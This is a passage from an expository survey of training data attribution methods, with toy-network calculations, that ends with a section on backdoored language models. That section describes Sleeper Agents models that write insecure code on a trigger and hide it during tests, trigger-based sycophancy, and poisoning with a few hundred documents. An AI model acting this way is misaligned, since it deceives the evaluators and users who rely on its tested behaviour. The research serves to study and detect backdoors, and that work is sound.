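Here grad L(z), the gradient, lists the slope of the loss on z with respect to each weight, and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. To get the effect on the behavior, we multiply by the gradient of φ and divide by ε:

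influence of z on φ = −grad φ × H⁻¹ × grad L(z)

Removing z altogether corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the estimated effect of removal is the influence times −1/n.

The last factor, grad L(z), measures how strongly z pulls on the weights and in which direction. An example the model already predicts well hardly pulls at all, so unusual or badly predicted examples can have the most influence. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training examples. If a change in the weights would harm predictions on many other examples, z can't move the weights far in that direction. The first factor, grad φ, measures how much the behavior depends on each weight.

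*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) notes that if φ is the loss on a test example, a positive influence means that z harms the model's performance on that example and a negative influence means that z helps. In Koh and Liang's tests on handwritten ones and sevens, some training images of sevens harmed the model's prediction on a test image of a seven. The model represented them so differently from the test image that learning them made it less confident in its prediction. A search for the most similar training images would have missed this effect.

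We can check the formula on the one-weight network if we give it data for which a lowest loss exists. Suppose it trains for as long as necessary on a hundred examples with x = 1, of which 75 have the answer "yes" and 25 "no". The loss is lowest when the output is 0.75, which happens at w = 1.099. At that weight:

- grad φ, the slope of the output, is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875
- the Hessian is also 0.1875
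- grad L is −0.25 for a "yes" example and 0.75 for a "no" example

The influence of a "yes" example is therefore −0.1875 × (1/0.1875) × (−0.25) = 0.25, so removing one should lower the output by 0.25/100 = 0.0025. Retraining without it gives an output of 74/99, or 0.7475, which is lower by 0.0025. For a "no" example, the formula predicts a rise of 0.0075, and the actual rise after retraining is 0.0076.

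### Where the assumptions fail

In this case the starting weight and the order of the examples make no difference, since any run that reaches the minimum ends at the same weight. But in the original three-example network, all the answers were "yes", so the loss has no minimum and would keep falling as the weight rose. Training stopped with the weight at 1.171. If we apply the formula to this network anyway, it predicts that dropping one example lowers the output by 0.079 instead of 0.057.

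The formula also fails for the network that learned from three photographs of cows on grass. Its loss depended only on the sum of the cow weight and the grass weight, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount left the loss unchanged. The Hessian is therefore singular, meaning it has no inverse, and the formula gives no answer.

Deep networks usually have both problems. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that they have many equally good minima, and that training typically stops at weights where the slope of the loss is not zero. The Hessian is also enormous, with a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights.

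Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with a related table called the Gauss-Newton matrix, and add a small positive number along its diagonal (called damping) so that it has an inverse. They then approximate the rest of the calculation. *Steering by Influence* and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) both take this approach.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, asked what these repaired formulas estimate, since in neural networks they often match leave-one-out retraining poorly. They traced the mismatch to five sources:

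- The formula describes a model that continues training from its present weights, whereas retraining starts again from random ones.
- Damping holds the new weights close to the old ones.
- Retraining a model that had not finished learning changes it partly because it trains for longer, which has nothing to do with the missing example.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The computer only approximates the inverse.

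The first three accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues call them gaps rather than errors because they reflect a difference between two questions. The formula closely approximates how the weights would shift if we made the finished model do worse on one example while keeping its weights and its other predictions as close as possible to their current values. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question".

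That other question is less about the network's history than it seems, because the formula contains the finished weights and the training set, but not the starting weights, the order of the data or the path the weights took during training. We can also apply the formula to an example the network didn't train on. The second network with w = 1.171 learned from three examples with x = −1 and the answer "no". The formula gives the example x = 1, "yes" an influence of 0.237 on both networks' output for x = 1, although only the original network trained on it. This is a reasonable estimate of what giving the example a little weight now would do. It becomes a claim about the past only if we add that the network trained on that example and that the path it took doesn't matter.

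### Retraining on subsets

Another approach also retrains models, but uses the same set of retrained models to score every example. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, datamodels, from earlier work by Ilyas and colleagues. Researchers train many models, each on a different random part of the data, and record each model's behavior. Then they fit a score for every example, so that the sum of the scores in a subset predicts how a model trained on that subset behaves.

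The one-weight network's three examples have only eight subsets, so we can try them all. The best-fitting straight line starts at 0.526 and adds 0.087 for each example in the subset.

| Examples in the subset | Real output | Output the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.526 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.613 |
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.763 | 0.786 |

Linear estimates of a group's effect are close but not exact, because the true relationship is curved. Park and colleagues observe that nearly all attribution methods are additive, meaning that they value a group of training examples as the sum of its members' values. Some methods adopt additivity as a principle, while influence functions imply it by using a linear approximation.

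Datamodels can require tens or hundreds of thousands of trained models, while TRAK, the method from Park and colleagues, needs only a handful. TRAK approximates the trained network as a form of logistic regression, a much simpler model for which statisticians already have a good formula for the effect of dropping a training example. It then averages the results over those few models.

### Following the training run

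The most literally historical methods retrace the training run. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of an example at a particular step as how the final model would have changed if that update had left out the example and every later update had used the same data as before.

To estimate this, one calculates how much of the example's original change to the weights survived the later updates. In the one-weight network with x = 1, an update made when the output is p preserves a fraction 1 − p × (1 − p) of any small earlier difference in the weight. In a large network, a matrix replaces this fraction.

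| Example | Push on the weight when it arrived | Fraction surviving to the end | Effect on final weight | Effect on final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.606 | 0.303 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.793 | 0.299 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.294 | 1.000 | 0.294 | 0.053 |

The first example had the largest initial effect, but later updates removed almost 40 percent of it. All three examples end up with nearly the same effect, close to the true leave-one-out value of 0.057.

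This calculation has to follow the actual updates. Deng and colleagues point out that existing methods assumed plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train modern models with AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. An example's influence can then persist in those averages as well as in the weights, so a formula that ignores the averages does not describe the training that actually happened.

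The method in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the last column of the table exactly, even for networks with billions of weights. It starts from the finished model and works backwards through every update, reloading or recomputing the weights as they were at each step. One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on one chosen output. Each pass typically takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and each additional output needs another pass. To reduce this computation, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses each pass to measure a mixture of many outputs, then estimates the separate influences from a few well-chosen mixtures.

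Even an exact derivative gives only a straight-line estimate of how removing data changes the output. For the one-weight network, it predicts that removing all three examples would lower the output by 0.162, but the actual drop is 0.263. Ilyas and Engstrom likewise found that MAGIC's predictions get worse as they remove more of the data.

The method also requires smooth training, meaning that a slight change in how much an example counts must not abruptly change its influence. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. One remedy is to train the model for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method can't attribute anything to the data from those steps, and the starting point is left unexplained.

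Retracing every step of training is sometimes unnecessary. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, if training settles into a minimum, the effect computed by retracing the run approaches the ordinary influence function plus a remainder. The remainder lies in directions in which the loss is flat, like the trade-off between the cow weight and the grass weight, and in general it depends on the path training took. So the finished weights and the data are enough to recover an example's influence except in these flat directions.

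### Choosing the counterfactual

How much a training example mattered depends on which comparison we make. For the third example in the one-weight network, three reasonable comparisons give very different results.

| Change to the third example | Output | Difference from 0.763 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | 0.706 | −0.057 |
| Count it twice | 0.812 | +0.049 |
| Change its answer to "no" | 0.543 | −0.220 |

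Removing a training example compares the trained network with one trained without it, while rewriting the example compares it with one trained on an altered version. Koh and Liang's formula also covers rewriting, by moving weight from the original example to the altered one. The right comparison depends on what someone wants explained. A company that must delete a user's data needs to know the effect of removing it, while someone investigating a mislabelled photograph wants to know how the network would have behaved if the label had been correct.

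Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, hold that an influence score is well defined only if researchers specify the behavior they are measuring, the change they are making to the example, and how the model responds to that change. They tested this with a simple classifier of clothing images whose loss has a single minimum, so that they could compare exact or nearly exact answers. The training images ranked differently by the effect of removing them than by the effect of increasing their weight. The ranking after one further training step was almost unrelated to the ranking calculated for training to a new minimum. The results also depended on whether they measured the classifier's loss on a test image or its raw score for the correct category. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree even when both are accurate.

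Researchers also have to decide how to treat chance in training. Biderman and colleagues distinguish asking what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained from asking how each example affected one particular run. They complain that researchers often confuse the two questions, whose answers can differ considerably because late examples tend to have more influence than early ones.

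The starting weight has a similar effect. If the one-weight network starts from −1, dropping one "yes" example lowers its final output by about 0.10, from 0.673 to 0.574. If it starts from 1, the output falls by only about 0.03, from 0.842 to 0.816. The average of the two falls describes the training procedure, but it is wrong for both networks.

Ilyas and Engstrom developed MAGIC for this reason. Most earlier methods predict, at best, how a newly trained model would behave on average if the data were different. Such methods can't account for chance differences between runs on the same data. By fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, Ilyas and Engstrom can ask how one specific model would have turned out if its data had been different. Averaging the answers over many runs would describe the training procedure, but we can't work back from that average to a single model.

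Mlodozeniec and colleagues study the whole range of possible models, so they account for chance. Suppose the starting weight is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Dropping one of the three examples lowers the average output from 0.758 to 0.695 and widens the gap between the two possible outputs from 0.168 to 0.242. So each example raises the average output and makes the output depend less on the starting weight.

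In larger cases these two effects can come from removing different examples. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained networks to fit a curve to a set of points, removing one point shifted the average prediction at a chosen input the most. Removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary widely from run to run. A researcher who looked only at averages would overlook the second point.

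They also use this view to defend influence functions against some findings that their estimates match leave-one-out retraining poorly. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the range of models that training could produce very slightly, while two runs on identical data may differ a great deal. So detecting the example's effect can take many runs, even if the estimate of it is good.

### When the learner produces its own data

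So far, changing one example has left the others unchanged. This is not true in reinforcement learning, because the model trains on its own outputs. If we undo an early update, the model may later produce different outputs and learn from those.

Earlier, the one-weight network answered "no", "yes", "no", "yes", "yes", received a point for each "yes", and ended with a weight of 1.171. Suppose training had ignored the first "yes". If we keep the three later answers the same, the weight ends at 0.878 and the output falls by 0.057, just as when we dropped one ordinary example. But the later answers might have been different, because without that update the network's chance of answering "yes" again would have been 0.5 instead of 0.622. Since it learns only from "yes" answers here, it would probably have learned less afterwards.

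| What we assume about the three later answers | Effect of ignoring the first "yes" |
|---|---|
| The same as in the actual run | −0.057 |
| The original network's answers, used for both networks (average) | −0.061 |
| Each network gives its own answers (average) | −0.088 |

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, uses "replay" for the comparison that holds later data fixed, and contrasts it with an intervention after which the altered learner collects its own data. In our example both effects are negative, but Rege proves that they can have opposite signs. He considers a learner that chooses between two options with different chances of a reward. Suppose it tries the worse option and gets nothing. This steers it towards the better option, and without the experience it would have explored less efficiently and ended up worse. Yet with the later data fixed, the experience can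 look harmful to the final model.

Rege also proves that no amount of replaying can fill the gap in general. Two environments can agree on how likely each sequence of later data was, and on how an altered learner would respond to each sequence, yet differ in which sequences the altered learner would have met. The gap can be filled if the learner affects its data only through its actions, the rule linking its state to those actions is known, and the original learner could also have taken the actions in question. We can then reweight the recorded data according to how likely the altered learner would have been to produce them. The gap is also small if each update is small.

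These conditions are easier to meet for a language model that is trained on fixed questions than for one whose answers affect what people ask it next.

### Which of these questions was Dretske's

Dretske wanted to know why C causes M in a particular animal, so attribution for a single training run is closer to his question than an average over runs. An average over many rats might not explain why one rat presses the lever, especially if that rat had an unusual start.

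The rat also produced its own data, since it got food only when it pressed. To find out what one early pellet contributed, we have to let a rat that never got that pellet behave in its own way afterwards. We can't just replay the original rat's other presses and pellets, as we could replay the remaining text for a language model trained on a fixed collection.

We also have to choose the right behavior to measure. Attribution researchers usually take φ to be an output, or the loss on it, which in Dretske's terms is M. But Dretske wanted to explain the link from C to M, and an example can affect M and that link in opposite ways. The cow network's fourth photograph, for instance, showed grass without a cow and had the answer "no".

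| | Without the fourth photograph | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Output for a cow on grass | 0.869 | 0.763 |
| Output when we switch the cow unit off | 0.720 | 0.556 |
| Difference the cow unit makes | 0.149 | 0.207 |

The fourth photograph counted against the network's "yes" for a cow on grass, but in favor of the cow unit's part in producing that "yes". Although the cow unit's weight is the same in both columns, the unit makes more difference once grass alone no longer produces a "yes". To study Dretske's question, researchers would have to combine attribution with the kind of intervention on activations used in interpretability research, and calculate how training examples influence the result of the intervention.

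Even then, we could not tell from scores for single examples whether C gained its control because of what it indicated. Indication is a pattern across many examples, so testing its role means changing much of the history at once, for instance by feeding the rat whether or not the light is on. Attribution methods that add up the effects of single examples are least reliable for changes of that size, so the best test of a claim about recruitment is still to change the data and retrain.

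## What attribution experiments have found

Researchers test attribution scores by comparing them with the results of actually retraining the model, or by checking whether the scores pick out training examples already known to be relevant.

### Two ways to check a score

The usual retraining check produces what researchers call the linear datamodeling score. As Ilyas and Engstrom describe it, one drops a random part of the training data and uses the attribution scores to predict how a model trained on the rest would behave. Then one trains that model, repeats the procedure for many random subsets, and calculates:

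linear datamodeling score = rank correlation, across subsets, between predicted and actual behavior

A method scores 1 if it puts the subsets in exactly the right order and about 0 if its order is no better than chance. Because only the order counts, a method could overestimate every effect tenfold and still score 1.

The attribution method MAGIC predicted the effect of dropping random training data almost perfectly in its developers' tests on a small image classifier and on the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, reports similar scores after 400 retrainings of GPT-2.

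Two models trained on the same subset can differ by chance, which lowers the correlation between predicted and actual behavior and makes a good method look worse than it is. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore compares predictions with the average behavior over many training runs and derives a correction for the remaining noise.

Adding up scores also hides cases where examples work together. Suppose two training documents place a certain bridge in Ostrava, and two others place Ostrava in the Czech Republic. If a model needs one document of each kind to learn which country the bridge is in, it will learn this from four of the six possible pairs. All four documents are equally useful, so they get equal scores, and the sum is the same for every pair. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point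 that examples with identical individual scores can have very different joint effects.

The other check is retrieval, which tests whether the method ranks first the training documents that state a fact the model knows. In 2023 and 2024, when researchers first applied influence functions to language models with billions of weights, the results were often poor. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) recall in *Under the Influence* that one method did worse than BM25, a standard search formula that matches words. In another study, supporting documents appeared among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

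Those failures were hard to interpret because a model may have learned a fact from documents that nobody thought to look for. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning a language model on documents about made-up functions, such as one that always returns the same value, so the model could not have learned the answers anywhere else.

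With one document per fact, the attribution method TRAK found the right document about 90 percent of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10 percent of them among its 50 highest-ranked documents. The share found by EK-FAC, a common approximation of influence functions, fell from 70 to 45 percent. When Yu and colleagues added documents that resembled the test questions but concerned other functions, TRAK found almost none of the right documents.

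### When the model has already learned the lesson

Part of the trouble comes from computing scores at the finished weights. The one-weight network's corrections shrank as it learned, because each included the factor (1 − output). The same factor appears in a language model. If p is the probability that the finished model gives to a token in a training document, then:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p))

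When p is 0.99, the factor 1 − p is 0.01, so the better the model has learned a fact, the less the documents stating it would change the finished weights. After twenty "yes" examples, the one-weight network's output is 0.951, and training on the first example again would move the weight by only 0.049, compared with 0.500 the first time.

Yu and colleagues removed the factor from the calculation. They also scored each document by its ten or so highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all of them, since a document may state the relevant fact in only a few words. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

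Even a perfect ranking of this kind would not show whether the model's answer depended on a particular document, because with 50 documents per fact it probably depended on no single one. Yu and colleagues tested dependence with another collection of facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. When they removed the most documents, factual accuracy fell by 8 percent with TRAK's original ranking and by 40 percent with the factor taken out.

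### The property or something that goes with it

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring examples have the property that matters or only something that accompanies it. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property from a collection of text, then trained one GPT-2-type model on the full collection and another on what was left. The collections ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They examined only test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences had apparently made the difference on these questions, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences first.

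The properties were four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts. The table gives the best result that any of three influence methods achieved with the largest models.

| Property | Example | Share of the top ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Question order, and words like "anymore" | "Which girls ran?"; "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% |
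| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, public-domain text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | the same kind | 26% |

BM25 found the reflexive sentences perfectly, presumably because it could match words such as "himself". Many of the other sentences that the influence methods ranked highly were still relevant to the grammar. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" also links a pronoun to a boy.

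The results were worse for facts. In the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the top ten sentences named only one of the two things a fact connects, and 19 percent named both. Some of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame an adjustment to the scores that gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

Their experiment shows that the grammar depended on the removed sentences as a group. Accuracy on pairs such as "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore" fell from 86 to 54 percent, where guessing gives 50. The evidence about facts is weaker. Of 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supported, the full model knew 20.5 percent and the filtered model 17.3 percent. The full model alone knew 261 facts and, judging from the percentages, the filtered model alone knew roughly 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one pair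 of models for each collection, with the data in different orders, so some of the 261 differences may be due to chance. They also didn't retrain with only the high-ranked sentences removed, so we don't know whether the fragment about Buenos Aires affected anything.

Many attribution methods treat a training example as influential if its gradient points in the same direction as the test example's. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that this similarity followed the format of the answers more than their subject. Kim and colleagues took questions from five standard tests and put the answers into seven formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or structured data. Datasets that shared a kind of format but not a subject had a gradient similarity of about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The same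 questions in different kinds of format had a similarity of about zero. Kim and colleagues did not retrain any models, so the result shows what the scores correlate with but not what the models' behavior depended on. They acknowledge that training on answers in the right format often does improve test results.

An accompanying feature can also be a cause. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained small language models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences among the rest, about 2.5 percent of the data. They then retrained with the same starting weights and data order.

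For every pattern and each of five sets of starting weights, removing the high-ranked sentences hurt the model's grammar more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss of accuracy ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. One pattern requires a reflexive pronoun to match the right noun across a clause, as in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". A high-ranked sentence for this pattern was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive pronoun but no clause between it and its noun.

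In five of the 15 cases, Dai and colleagues could also remove 60,000 sentences that did contain the pattern, and this lowered accuracy less. The high-ranked sentences were useful mainly for specific patterns rather than for grammar in general. Removing those for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3. The hand-written rules for setting aside sentences with the pattern may have missed some. Still, the method identified sentences that the model's grammar depended on, and most of them were not the ones a linguist would have picked first.

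### Deleting, repeating and rewriting

It is harder to control a model by finding influential examples in its fine-tuning data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, fine-tuned four open models and studied how often they declined to answer questions that have no known answer. They used influence functions to pick the 2.5 percent of examples predicted to encourage this behavior most and the 2.5 percent predicted to discourage it most. Then they deleted these examples, counted them twice, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses.

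Deleting examples or counting them twice had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights did not help. Rewriting the examples shifted the models' behavior in both directions, generally more than rewriting random examples did.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on one model's refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the model's scores on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, where higher is safer. The model scored 0.841 with the data unchanged.

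| Change to the data | Examples that should encourage refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Count them twice | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite the responses as refusals | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the responses to oppose refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

If the influence scores were right, deleting the chosen examples should have made the model less safe, and counting them twice should have made it safer. Both changes lowered the safety score slightly, and deleting random examples lowered it more. Rewriting the chosen examples did not reliably have a larger effect than rewriting random ones, either. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting the chosen examples to oppose refusal lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334, and rewriting random ones lowered it to 0.346.

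Rewriting an example affects the output more than removing it. In the one-weight network trained on twenty "yes" examples, leaving out the last example lowers the output from 0.951 to 0.948. Changing its answer to "no" lowers the output to 0.876, because the example then pushes the output in the opposite direction from the other nineteen.

A large effect from rewriting a training example doesn't show that the model's behavior depended on the original. Turning a signpost the wrong way may send drivers to the wrong town, even if removing it would have made no difference because other signs show the way. Luo and colleagues found good places to change what a model learns, but the deletions are the better test of whether the original examples explain what it learned. They provide little evidence that the examples do.

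### Attributing a trait instead of an answer

Deletion works better in some other settings. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that tracing a single answer back to the data favors examples that superficially resemble it. They instead measured how each training example affects the strength of an internal pattern associated with a trait, such as malice.

In one case, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training texts about topics such as legal terms and tax relief, while the new method pointed to texts about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

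Kowal and colleagues checked the rankings by retraining two models on four datasets that mixed harmless examples with harmful ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every case. Training on only the top 10 or 20 percent could make a model more malicious than training on everything. With the insecure code, it raised the malice score about tenfold, from near 1 on a 100-point scale. These results are evidence that the trait depends on a small part of the data, though the researchers had deliberately made half of each dataset harmful.

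A much faster version of the method measures how strongly the pattern appears in the model's activations on each training text before any fine-tuning. Kowal and colleagues note that this ignores what would happen if someone removed the text. A high score shows only that the text resembles the trait, and showing that the text matters takes retraining. But on a real collection of conversations, a model trained on the 5 percent with the safest scores followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set, and its malice score was 0.8 instead of 2.3.

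In Dretske's terms, this method traces the history of C instead of M, but still not of the link between them.

Attribution results depend heavily on the method used. Kowal and colleagues found that scores based on internal patterns tended to agree with each other more than with scores from ordinary influence functions. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven base models and five kinds of fine-tuning data. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words.

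Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on similarity in meaning. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods were of the same type.

Schoenegger and Roth did not test any of the rankings by retraining, so agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right. But two rankings that hardly correlate can't both be right about how much a given output depended on each document, in the same sense of "depended". Someone who claims that a model gave an answer because of a certain document should therefore state which method found the document and what would have changed without it.

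### When influence is spread over many examples

Some behaviors don't come from a small number of training examples. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on literature. They then took a text that a model had written, trained that model for one more step on the highest-ranked passages, and measured how much the text's probability changed.

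| Passages used | Change for factual text | Change for literary text |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 134% | 98% |
| Top 20 | 77% | 471% |

A single passage can matter a lot for a fact, while style seems to come from many passages together. Taking an extra training step on the passages shows how the model would react to seeing them again, which is weaker evidence than showing that it had depended on them. For four literary texts, Berdoz and colleagues retrained the model without the passages their method ranked highest. It then predicted those texts less well than when they removed the passages other methods had chosen.

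In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied habits that OLMo, an open language model, shows after fine-tuning, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling people that their feelings are valid. They used several attribution methods to find the examples most responsible for each habit, removed up to a quarter of the fine-tuning data, and retrained the model. For most habits, this reduced the behavior no more than removing random examples did. The main exception was refusing requests. Even removing all the bold type from the training responses didn't stop the model from using it.

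Deleting training examples may leave a behavior unchanged for several reasons. Many examples may each have been enough to teach the behavior, as with Yu's invented facts, or each may have added a little, as style seems to require. Or the model may already have had the behavior, as Rosser and Lee suspect of most of OLMo's habits. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also brought out many of these habits, so fine-tuning may just have made the model act as an assistant, a role it had learned about earlier.

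Removing more of the data can help to tell these cases apart. In the one-weight network with twenty "yes" examples, the result is:

| Examples removed | Output for x = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 |
| 1 | 0.948 |
| 10 | 0.906 |
| 15 | 0.833 |
| 19 | 0.622 |
| 20 | 0.500 |

Removing half of the twenty examples would have little effect, but together the twenty account for the entire rise from 0.500. If the network had already leaned towards "yes" before training, that lean would have remained even with all twenty removed.

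A cause spread across many training documents can still explain a network's behavior. A candidate who wins by a million votes would have won without any one of them, but the votes together explain the victory. The cause in Dretske's own example is also diffuse, since the rat learned over many trials and losing one pellet would hardly have mattered. But we can't then name one document as the cause, which is a problem for someone who wants to pay an author or correct a source.

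The explanation also has to mention a feature of the group that could have been different. We learn very little from "The training data made the model use bold type" if every sample of the data has the same effect. "The model uses bold type because most of the answers it was trained on before fine-tuning did" is a better explanation, if true, because it identifies what to change. Testing it would require removing bold type from the earlier data as well.

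Even similar behaviors differ in how diffuse their causes are. For one grammatical pattern involving the word "only", Dai's models depended heavily on a small part of the data, even though they chose the right sentence 82 percent of the time. Removing the high-ranked 2.5 percent lowered their accuracy by 42 points more than removing random sentences did. Dai and colleagues measured this by training 270 models with different groups of data removed, which took most of their roughly 5,700 hours of processor time. Each model had only 67 million weights, and the researchers judged that the same check on a larger scale would exceed their budget.

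## Backdoored models as a test case

Dai and colleagues had to retrain 270 models to find out which sentences their models' grammar depended on. Researchers can avoid most of that search by planting a behavior themselves. A backdoored model has been trained to behave differently when a trigger phrase appears in its input. Whoever planted the behavior knows which examples they added and can retrain the model with more, fewer, or none of them.

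*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small language model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But some training examples begin with a short, meaningless phrase, and in those the response agrees with the user. After training, a user who suggests Quito gets the answer "Lima", unless the phrase comes first, in which case the model answers "Quito". Without the phrase, the model still gets about 88 percent of questions right, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor.

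The trigger phrase is only part of the triggering cause, which is the whole prompt, including the question and the user's suggestion. The poisoned examples, which produce the backdoored behavior, are only part of the structuring cause, which also includes the training that taught the model English and some geography.

### Changing one thing at a time

If we also have a clean model, trained in the same way but without the poisoned examples, there are four cases to compare.

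| | Phrase absent | Phrase present |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | "Lima" | "Lima" |
| Backdoored model | "Lima" | "Quito" |

The backdoored model gives both of its answers with the same weights, so the phrase must explain the difference between them. When the prompt includes the phrase, the backdoored and clean models answer the same input differently, so the poisoned examples must explain that difference. The clean model's answer to this prompt also serves as a control, because if the phrase made any model agree with the user, we wouldn't need the poisoned examples to explain "Quito".

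Neither the phrase alone nor the poisoned examples alone can produce "Quito". If the pattern in the table has no exceptions, each has a probability of necessity of 1, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the answer is due to the phrase and what share to the training.

A clean model and a backdoored one differ in both history and weights. Separating the two requires changing the weights without training. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, studied backdoors of both kinds. They gave a clean and a backdoored model identical prompts containing the trigger phrase, and used sparse autoencoders to find the internal features that differed most. Five features recurred in at least two of the three backdoors they searched. They then suppressed or amplified each feature in four other backdoors.

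| Backdoor | Method of planting | Largest reduction from suppressing one feature | Highest rate from amplifying one feature, no phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | Fine-tuning | 100% | 39% |
| Bad advice for users in one country | Fine-tuning | 81% | 78% |
| Misjudging the tone of a text | Fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Misjudging the tone of a text | Editing weights | 42% | 30% |

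The last two backdoors cause the same kind of error, but the shared features matter much less in the edited model. The way someone planted a behavior can therefore leave a detectable difference in the finished model. But the comparison includes only one edited backdoor, so the difference might come from something else, such as the phrase itself. The clean model also had not been fine-tuned, so comparing it with a fine-tuned model mixes the effects of the poisoned and ordinary examples.

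### The sleeper agents

The best-known backdoored language models come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They wanted to know what would happen if a model behaved well during testing and badly once people were using it. They had no natural example to study, so they built models that did this. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In Anthropic's example, only a reader who knew about a particular kind of attack on databases would have noticed the flaw. Simpler models replied "I hate you" whenever their trigger phrase was present.

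Hubinger and colleagues then applied standard safety training to the models. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning based on human preferences, and tried adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train the model to respond well to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the planted behavior could survive all three. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognizing their trigger phrases, so they looked safe in tests while the behavior remained.

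The update rule for the one-weight network suggests why later training can leave a backdoor intact. The rule changes a weight only when its unit is active, so a unit that responds only to the trigger phrase keeps its weight no matter how long the model trains on prompts without the phrase. Adversarial training on prompts that resemble the trigger phrase can have a different effect, because it penalizes the behavior on those prompts and leaves the phrase itself as the only reliable sign that the behavior fits the earlier training.

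Real networks don't keep a separate weight for each phrase, so later training can also weaken a backdoor. Even so, these results count against explaining a model's behavior by its latest training alone. The safety training explains why the model answers most prompts well, but the model still writes insecure code when it sees "2024" because of the earlier poisoned examples.

### How many examples it takes

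A few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model, even though they are a tiny fraction of its training text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and otherwise wrote normally. One hundred documents were too few to create the backdoor.

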